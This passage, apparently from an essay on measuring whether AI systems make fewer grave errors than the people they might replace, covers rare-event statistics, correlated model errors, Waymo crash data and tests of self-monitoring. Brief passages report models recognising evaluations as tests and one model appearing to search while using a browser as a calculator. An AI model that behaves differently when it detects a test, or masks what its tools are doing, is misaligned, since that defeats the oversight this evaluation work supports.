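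These figures depend on independent cases and accurate grading. If 1,250 cases come from 125 customers with ten each, and each customer's ten always turn out alike, the test has only 125 independent observations, and the limit is 2.4% instead of 0.24%. If the graders overlook half of the grave errors, the limit doubles. A change to the model, its instructions or the documents it searches can also make the old cases a poor guide to the new system.

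### Learning more from fewer cases

An organisation with old records can start by replaying them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times too low. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. This seems to have happened mainly because the simulation differed from the real service. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its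 predecessor was about as accurate overall, though replaying was more accurate where behaviour had changed substantially.

Replaying gives the right mix of cases, but the rule of three still applies. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the excess.

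That correction is called reweighting. Each error in the test counts in proportion to how common its kind of case is in the job, divided by how common it is in the test:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ/Qᵢ,

where N is the number of test cases, fᵢ is 1 for a grave error and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the probabilities of drawing case i in the job and in the test. Suppose that 8 of the system's 10 grave errors fall in a dangerous 5% of its cases. A test of 2,000 such cases would turn up about 32 grave errors, where 2,000 ordinary cases would turn up 2. Multiplying the dangerous cases' rate of 1.6% by their 5% share gives 0.08%, a fairly precise figure for most of the risk. But the other 95% of the work still needs testing. A clean record in 1,000 of those cases would leave room for a further 0.29% overall, which is more than the system's entire true rate. As Zhao points out, no weighting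 can make up for a region that nobody sampled.

Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed when failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They used short rounds of testing to find which versions a model tended to get wrong, then sampled those versions more heavily and reweighted the results to compensate. For the same precision, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs in the best case and about four times as many in a less favourable one. In three examples, one value of one number accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One small OpenAI model's failures on a problem about golf balls occurred mostly when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Real work rarely comes from a template with a known list of values, so an employer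 would have to guess where the failures cluster, and could guess wrong.

Planting hazards in the test is a cruder version of the same idea. An employer could write 300 cases in which the obvious drug would be dangerous because of an allergy. If the system handles all of them safely, the rule of three puts its failure rate on that hazard below 1%. If the hazard arises in one real case in 100, it leads to a grave error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases overall. Showing this takes 300 planted cases instead of 30,000 ordinary ones. The estimate depends on a reliable figure for how common the hazard is. It also covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and it fails if the system behaves differently because it recognises the test. In the OpenAI study, a model asked to spot tests identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations, but labelled only about 5%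 of real conversations as tests. Planted cases should therefore look like real work and be mixed in with it.

Near misses are grave errors that did no harm because somebody caught them or because of luck. They are more common than disasters in a well-run workplace, so they give an earlier warning. To estimate harm from them, an employer has to know the number of near misses for each grave error that gets through. In the running example, the person has 3 near misses for every 2 undetected grave errors, but the AI system may have a different ratio. Six near misses in its log could be 6 of 10 grave errors, or 6 of 60. A fall in recorded near misses can also mean that the system has got worse at noticing its errors.

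### Running the same case many times

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same case. Rabanser and colleagues contrast two ways of scoring repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where somebody can pick out the good attempt. The stricter pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, and its runs are independent, then

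pass^k = pᵏ, averaged over the tasks.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to employ because its failures are predictable.

Repeated runs also uncover rare bad answers that a single run can miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random attempts at each. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary professional errors, because the requests were for harmful help and few workplace cases get 10,000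 attempts.

Rerunning a case can't replace testing a new one. If a system handles 250 cases eight times each without a grave error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is between 0.15% and 1.2%. The lower figure applies if the runs are as informative as 2,000 separate cases, and the higher one if all runs of a case have the same outcome. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rephrasing could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an employer should vary the phrasing as well as repeat the run.

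Angell and colleagues avoided 10,000 runs per request by altering the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became more common, sampling from the altered version, and reweighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial systems don't have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the computation to partial answers that seem likely to turn out harmful. Their method also relies on the model's internal signals. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, caution that such methods can be biased or produce an estimate of zero when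 the event is rare enough, so a zero from one of them is no more reassuring than a zero from a short test.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach is to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimated the probability p that each test query would produce a given bad output. They converted it into a score,

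ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten.

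A factor of ten is a lot when the decision depends on whether the system makes 5 grave errors or 10. The forecast also rests on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. The study extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries. That assumption would fail if, for example, a clinic started taking patients from a new hospital. I would be more inclined to trust such a forecast when it predicts many grave errors than when it predicts few.

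*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find rare behaviour using only the model's answers. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, and on commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts are artificial strings of words, and the team says the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. The team tested for excessively long and repetitive answers, which get worse by degrees. The search might miss an error such as a tenfold overdose, which may have no milder version to lead the search towards it.

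### When every copy makes the same mistake

Two workforces with the same rate of grave errors can carry different risks. A hundred clerks have different habits and gaps in their knowledge, so the others often avoid a mistake that one makes with a certain kind of form. A hundred copies of one model have the same gaps, so they can misread that form in every office on the same day. The technology writer Om Malik observed in April 2026 that human mistakes are usually local, while a model can repeat one wherever it works. The average number of errors may be no higher, but more of them happen together, which matters if a business could survive ten scattered claims but not a thousand at once. An advantage of using identical copies is that one correction can fix them all.

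Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer removes some random slips but not these shared mistakes. When Kim, Gu and colleagues did this, the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular inputs.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier comparison of 37 models, found 160 questions out of more than 12,000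 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

The 60% figure applies only when both models are already wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that a second model will share the first one's error. Two systems that are each wrong in 3% of cases would both be wrong in 0.09% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 3% if they always failed together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also counts cases where only one model is wrong. It runs each model five times on a question, pairs every run of one model with every run of the other, and divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong.

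The evidence that people's mistakes vary more is weaker. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study that found different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's, but it didn't measure professional errors. Coworkers who trained at the same school or follow the same faulty checklist can also make the same mistakes. An employer can check by giving the same difficult cases to several members of staff and to the system, and counting how often they get the same cases wrong.

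### Failure targets from aviation and industry

Some industries set numerical limits on dangerous failures. The US aviation regulator's limit, for example, is one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest level in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. That figure is the strict end of the standard's range for safety functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown.

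By the rule of three, demonstrating the SIL 4 figure by testing alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure. The aviation target would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rely largely on other evidence, such as analysis of the design and backup components. If two components each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion uses. But if half of each component's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in 200,000 uses. Language models often share errors, so a second model can't be assumed to give the protection of an independent backup.

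The units also differ, since a flight hour, a demand on a shutdown valve and a legal file are different amounts of exposure. Losing an aircraft is much worse than most errors that an office would call grave. A valve has a precise specification, but experts can disagree about whether a piece of advice was a failure. The engineering targets also don't describe how well people do the job now. In the running example, the person lets 2 grave errors in 10,000 cases do harm, which is 20 times the SIL 4 figure. An employer who held an AI system to the SIL 4 figure could reject one that did serious harm far less often than the person it would replace.

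## Measuring the people who do the job now

An employer deciding whether to replace staff with an AI system needs to compare the two, but it may know less about the staff than about the system. It can test the system on thousands of cases, while its evidence about the staff may be a file of complaints and a general impression that they are careful. Measuring the staff can change the decision as much as measuring the system does.

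### Building a fair baseline

The staff and the system should handle the same cases, with the same information and in the time the job normally allows. Graders should then apply one severity scale to all the work without knowing whether a person or the system did it. Such a test is easy to bias by accident. Summarising a case in a paragraph of text favours the system, because a doctor would normally see the patient and could ask questions. The test favours the doctor if it allows an unhurried hour in a quiet room, since doctors usually have a full waiting room. People also tend to take more care when they know somebody is watching, so it is often better to audit work they have already finished.

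The baseline should cover whoever is on duty, including the new recruit and the person at the end of a night shift. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study of driverless cars by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, points out that average human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Leaving those drivers out would show how well a person could drive, which the researchers consider a legitimate but different question. An employer deciding whether to replace staff should first compare the system with the staff as they are. But if a checklist or some training would cheaply halve the staff's grave errors, the employer should also compare the system with the improved staff.

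People's errors are also less likely to be recorded. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites federal estimates that drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure somebody. Driverless car companies have had to report far more of their minor incidents. An employer who compares a system's complete log with complaints about its staff will make the staff look better than they are. The employer can avoid this by taking a random sample of finished work from both and checking each sample equally thoroughly.

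Such an audit finds only the errors that nobody caught, which are the ones the employer most needs to know about. For the person in the running example, it would find the 2 undetected grave errors directly, without anyone having to measure the original 5 or the share noticed. But if an audit of 10,000 files found 2 such errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per 10,000. Old records can narrow this range, because there is usually far more human work than machine work to examine. Teoh and colleagues compared about 222 billion miles of human driving with 50 million by Waymo, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty in their comparison comes from the Waymo data.

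### How often people make grave errors

Human rates of grave error vary widely between jobs. Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) had observers check 4,481 filled prescriptions in 50 American pharmacies. They found 77 errors, an accuracy rate of 98.3%, and judged 5 of them clinically important. That is about 11 per 10,000 prescriptions, close to the rate of grave errors for the AI system in the running example, though "clinically important" may be a lower bar than "grave". With only 5 errors to count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 380.

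Driving is very different because human drivers are rarely involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 cases of human drivers being involved in fatal crashes in the areas where Waymo operated, or one for every 45 million miles. Someone driving 12,000 miles a year would take nearly 4,000 years to cover that distance. Human drivers are therefore hard to match on fatal crashes, even when drunk drivers are included.

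### Which of their own errors people notice

People notice some of their errors quickly. In experiments that Patrick Rabbitt published in 1966, people pressed keys in response to signals and corrected most of their wrong presses without anyone pointing them out. The corrections were typically faster than ordinary correct responses. In the early 1990s, researchers found an electrical signal in the brain that peaks within about a tenth of a second of such an error. These errors are slips, in which someone intends the right action but carries out another, so the intention is still there to compare with the action.

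A mistaken judgement is harder to notice than a slip, because the person does what they intended but the intention is wrong. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) describes a study by David Woods of 23 experienced nuclear power crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their errors of execution but none of their misdiagnoses of the plant's condition, which were noticed only when somebody else looked at the problem. Other studies that Reason compares show a much smaller gap, with people detecting about 86% of slips and a little over 70% of mistakes. The crews were under pressure and tended to fixate on their first explanation, which may account for some of the difference. But grave errors in medicine or law are often misjudgements, and the crews' results are a reason not to assume that a professional will catch them.

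Doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists four written cases to diagnose, two easier and two harder. Accuracy fell from 55% on the easier cases to 6% on the harder ones, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. Four cases, two of them chosen to be difficult, are weak evidence of how often doctors are wrong in practice. But Schneier and Sanders' observation that people often admit what they don't know seems to apply better to somebody who has never studied calculus than to a specialist with a plausible wrong answer.

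This affects how good the AI system has to be. In the running example, the system has to notice 8 of its 10 grave errors because the person notices 3 of 5. If all 5 of the person's errors were misjudgements and the person noticed none, the system would need to notice only 5 of its 10. An employer who assumes that staff notice their own errors could therefore reject a system that would do less harm than they do.

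### Waymo's record by severity of injury

Driverless taxis provide the most developed comparison of this kind, because crashes are graded by injury in official records and Waymo publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their record with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same places. The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from Waymo's percentages.

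| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's advantage is largest for the most serious crashes, the opposite of the pattern in the running example. Under 2% of its injury crashes are serious, compared with nearly 6% in the benchmark. Waymo has had only about three serious crashes, so its reduction in such crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. It confirms their severity from police reports and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get a report in time, so a few late reports could also change the figure. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about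 90%.

The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are generally more common in dense areas. It raises the any-injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that no one reports to the police, but leaves the other two rows uncorrected, which probably understates its advantage there. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage records don't include it.

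These choices can change the human baseline fivefold. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the figure for human drivers is 1.27 in the study by Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and different years and didn't add unreported crashes. Instead, they read the report of each driverless crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was still well below both baselines, by 90% and 76% respectively. Across all four areas in the independent study, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. It did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but that result is based on two crashes.

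Some of the apparent gap in severity comes from empty cars. About half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across all US operators of driverless cars, using crashes with a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Occupancy can't explain all of Waymo's record, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and Waymo's airbag crashes are also down by 82%.

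Jang also found that towing is a misleading sign of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159, even though the automated car was usually standing still when it was hit. Fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Employers could make a similar error by treating every case that a system escalates as a serious failure, when a person with the same doubt would have asked a colleague.

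Waymos make a different mix of mistakes from human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One car ran over a teenager's foot after he got out while it was moving. It stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, while a human driver would presumably have noticed.

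Another Waymo stopped just past a freeway entrance in October 2025. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The benchmark comparison leaves this crash out because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Police data also omit vehicles that nobody hits, so the exclusion treats Waymos and human drivers alike, but it could hide harm caused by a system whose typical mistake is to stop in other people's way.

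An average crash rate is also a poor way to detect a fault shared by the whole fleet. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall after several Waymos had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo's record isn't evidence that other companies' cars are safe, either. Most other companies publish little or no mileage data, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), inconsistent reporting means there is no common standard for judging their safety claims.

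### What the mileage shows about deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman applied the rule of three when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, which Koopman expected to take about 20 years at that pace. Waymo grew so fast that it had driven nearly that far by June 2026, but with at least one death.

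The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes two fatal crashes involving a Waymo. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. Neither Waymo clearly caused a death, but the figures for human drivers also count everyone involved, regardless of fault.

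At the human rate in Waymo's areas, 271.3 million miles would produce about six involvements in fatal crashes. If Waymo's total is still two, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 6.3 involvements over that mileage, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 2.2. So deaths alone don't quite show that Waymo is no worse than human drivers, and they fall far short of showing a 95% improvement. Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because its mileage is limited.

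The unit of counting also matters. A crash between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicle involvements. The Argument accuses Bloomberg's sceptical article *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) of using deaths per mile for human drivers and involvements per mile for Waymo, which makes Waymo look worse.

The Argument says it is reasonable to infer fewer deaths from the large falls in injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. That inference holds if fatal crashes are mostly worse versions of the crashes that Waymo already avoids. It is weaker if self-driving cars kill people in ways that human drivers don't. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. Bloomberg notes that a human driver would probably have stopped. A falling injury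 rate wouldn't necessarily show whether such failures had become rarer.

### The cost of demanding too much

Asking for evidence about rare disasters can itself lead to deaths. While a better system waits for approval, people go on making their usual errors, and those who can't get a doctor or a lawyer go without one. In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen argues that AI only has to outperform the person who is actually available. That person will, on average, have average skill, and in a remote village there may be nobody. Nielsen thinks average outcomes should decide whether AI can replace people, and that outliers are useful mainly for improving the next version. His main example is driverless cars. He takes a 93% fall in injury claims, assumes that deaths would fall as much, and estimates that AI drivers would save almost 40,000 American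 lives a year.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared how many lives would be saved by allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average driver and by waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the earlier start saved more lives in nearly all conditions over the first 15 years, and in every condition the researchers explored over the long term. The saving could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

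Some critics want a stricter standard. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of driverless cars, and who rejects the reply that human drivers would have killed people anyway. But a drug trial normally has a control group. Investigators treating a fatal disease expect deaths among patients who get the drug, and they check whether there are more or fewer than among those who don't.

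A severity test also compares the machine with people, so it doesn't require perfection, and it can favour the machine. The Argument puts Waymo at about half the human rate for all reported crashes and a tenth for serious ones. Its advantage looks smaller across all crashes partly because people often leave minor ones unreported, so counting every crash equally would underrate Waymo. Kalra and Groves measure safety in deaths, so their argument is already about the gravest outcome.

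Nielsen's position is closer to a severity test than it first appears, because an average of harm includes the outliers, which can dominate it. In the running example, with a severity weight of 100 and detection left out, the person's 5 grave errors make up half of the total harm. Nielsen also allows for several measures, either weighted together or with a pass required on each. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone has enough data on the rare errors to calculate that average.

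The cars in the RAND model are already 10% safer than human drivers, whereas an employer has to find out whether its system is better at all. Suppose a person lets through 2 grave errors in every 10,000 cases, and the system might let through either 1 or 4. For every 10,000 cases, waiting would lead to one extra grave error if the system's figure is 1, and early use would lead to two extra if it is 4. Looking only at grave errors, the employer should go ahead if it thinks 1 is more than twice as likely as 4. It could reasonably accept worse odds if it would quickly find out that the system was worse and could switch it off.

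The objection holds when people demand evidence that can only come from using the system. If regulators had required proof about deaths before allowing driverless taxis, Waymo could never have driven the miles needed to supply it. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Injury and airbag figures were available much earlier and were good enough to justify continuing, even though they did not settle the question of deaths.

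The same holds where the alternative is no service. In NOHARM, recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Suppose the staff in the running example can handle only 8,000 of the 10,000 cases, and 1 in 100 of the people they turn away comes to serious harm. The staff let through 1.6 grave errors on average, and 20 of the 2,000 people turned away come to serious harm, for a total of 21.6. If the system took all 10,000 cases and noticed none of its grave errors, it would do serious harm in 10, so replacing the staff would be better than changing nothing. But keeping the staff and giving the system only the 2,000 cases they can't reach would reduce the total to 3.6.

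## How to test whether a system notices its own grave errors

The person in the running example notices 3 of 5 grave errors, so the AI system has to notice 8 of its 10 to leave as few undetected. "Noticing" covers several abilities, and an employer should test them separately because a system can have one without the others. Suppose that an AI system pays a company's invoices and a fraudster sends it one with altered bank details. The system might predict that it would get such an invoice wrong, report low confidence as it approves the payment, find the mistake on a later check, recall the money, or hold the payment and pass the invoice to a person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists knowing one's limitations, estimating one's confidence, noticing errors and correcting them as separate abilities.

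### Five abilities and their tests

An employer can test whether a system predicts its own failures by asking it, before each case, whether it will do the work, ask for help or decline. The system must then attempt every case, including those it declined, so the employer can check whether it was right to decline. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, ran a test of this kind with 72 questions. A right answer without help earned full credit, a right answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a model with at least an even chance of being right had no reason to ask for a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered nearly every question directly, which may reflect these incentives rather than a failure to foresee its errors.

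Prediction also depends on the information available to the system at that stage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which a model may still get wrong with more training data, from novel cases, which are unlike its training data. A filter that checks only the case, not the model's answer, typically catches only novel cases. It would probably let a well-forged invoice through because the invoice resembles the training data.

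Doubt during the work is easier to measure. The system states a probability of being right with each answer, and the employer compares these probabilities with the results. The scale needs to separate high probabilities from one another. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a model place an earlier answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the highest class covers everything from 0.9 to 1. That may be enough for multiple-choice questions, but the system in the running example makes a grave error in only 1 case in 1,000, so nearly all its work could fall into that class. Stated confidence can also mislead because it concerns whether an answer is right, not how much harm a wrong one would do, so a system can be 99% sure of a payment and still be right to hold it.

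To see whether a system finds errors afterwards, the employer returns its finished work and asks it to keep or withdraw each piece. Cacioli's main measure is the rate at which a model withdraws wrong answers minus the rate at which it withdraws right ones. The test needs a supply of the system's own errors. Planted errors take less work to obtain but may be easier to find. A system that wrongly treats two drugs as safe together will probably approve its own prescription on rereading, though it might spot a dose that somebody else had altered. If the employer asks "are you sure?" only about wrong answers, the question can also reveal that they are wrong. If nobody will ask the system to review its work during the real job, the result overstates what it will notice there.

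Correction needs its own test, because a system can detect an error without being able to fix it. The employer has the system revise a mixture of right and wrong work, without saying which is which, and grades both versions on the same severity scale. Counting repairs can hide a grave new error, even if new mistakes are subtracted. A system that fixes 100 misspelt names but redirects one correct payment to a stranger would still have a net count of 99 improvements.

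A system's ability to stop and escalate matters most where the harm is irreversible. The employer has to test this in a setting where the system can act. For the invoices, this means a copy of the payment software with no real money, a way to reach a person, and a log of every action. A written warning doesn't count if the system sends the payment anyway. The result can be misleading if the test instructions encourage escalation but the real job's instructions emphasise clearing the queue.

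### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Rabanser and colleagues use three standard scores for stated confidence. Calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N the total number of answers, a_b the share of the group that is right, and c_b its average confidence.

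The usual name for the pairwise measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It counts ties as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) / all pairs.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

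Suppose that two systems each answer ten questions and get eight right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 95% on the eight right answers, 70% on the two wrong ones | 0.18 | 1 | 0.10 |

The system that always reports 80% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The other system is badly calibrated, since 70% is far too high for answers that are never right, but an employer who sent all its answers below 80% to a person would catch both of its errors. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a lack of discrimination. If answers at 70% confidence keep turning out wrong, the employer can treat 70% as a warning, but no adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones when all have the same confidence.

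The Brier score reflects both properties, and a system gets its best expected score by reporting its true estimate. But the score also rewards plain accuracy. Princeton's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so the system in the running example would get 0.97 by reporting 97% confidence in every case.

Discrimination can also vary with the difficulty of the task. Psychologists allow for this with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of ability at the task (Liu, Gani and colleagues, *Metacognition in LLMs*, 2026). This makes it fairer to compare the self-knowledge of a strong system with that of a weak one. The ratio is less useful for hiring decisions, because customers suffer from the errors that remain, whatever the system's ability.

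### Counting the grave errors that the system flags

All of these scores treat a misspelt name and a stolen payment as equal failures. The employer needs the share of grave errors that the system flags in time:

s = grave errors flagged before they do harm / all grave errors.

It should always report this with the false-alarm rate:

f = correct pieces of work flagged / all correct pieces of work.

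The employer should define "in time" by setting a deadline for each kind of action, such as the moment when a payment can no longer be recalled. The employer should also measure both figures for the staff, since careful people delay some good work too.

A system can notice most of its errors but miss most of the grave ones. Suppose the system in the running example flags 240 of its 300 errors and 970 of its 9,700 correct cases, so it catches 80% of its errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a flag counts as low confidence and no flag as high confidence, its AUROC is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85, well above the best score of 0.75 in Princeton's tracker. But suppose 239 of the flagged errors are minor and only 1 is grave. Then 9 grave errors get through, compared with the person's 2. For grave errors alone, the AUROC is (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5, which is no better than chance. This could happen if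 most minor errors came from smudged invoices, which look doubtful, and most grave errors came from forgeries good enough to look genuine.

Even if the system flagged 8 of the 10 grave errors, the sample would be too small to show much. The 95% interval for the true share it flags runs from about 44% to 97%, so it might miss fewer than 1 in 10 grave errors or more than half. The person's 3 out of 5 is even less certain, with an interval from about 15% to 95%, so the target of 8 is uncertain too.

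A system with a perfect record would have to flag at least 17 grave errors to put the bottom of the interval above 80%. A system that actually notices 90% of its grave errors would have to make about 110 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that it notices more than 80%. At 1 grave error per 1,000 cases, that means about 110,000 ordinary cases. The employer can collect the errors faster by testing the most dangerous kinds of case, but then has to reweight the results, since the system may notice some kinds of grave error much better than others.

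### Trading coverage for risk

A system that is allowed to abstain can make fewer errors by answering fewer cases. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the average loss on those cases. C. K. Chow worked out decades ago when such a system should answer. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where a system should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure.

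An employer may not know what an escalation costs but know how many its staff can review in a day. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved both versions of the problem in 1957, one with a fixed penalty for abstaining and one with a limit on how often the system may abstain. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove that the same kind of strategy is best whether the employer sets a penalty for abstaining, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. Under that strategy, the system ranks cases by expected loss and abstains on those above a cut-off.

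Chow's 1970 paper counted all errors alike, which can make abstention look safer than it is. If the system in the running example hands over the 1,210 cases it flagged, it still handles 87.9% of the cases, and its error rate on them falls from 3% to 0.7%. Its rate of grave errors rises slightly, from 0.100% to 0.102%, because it has handed over 12.1% of the cases but only 10% of the grave errors. Later researchers extended Chow's rule to losses of any size, so an employer can weight errors by severity.

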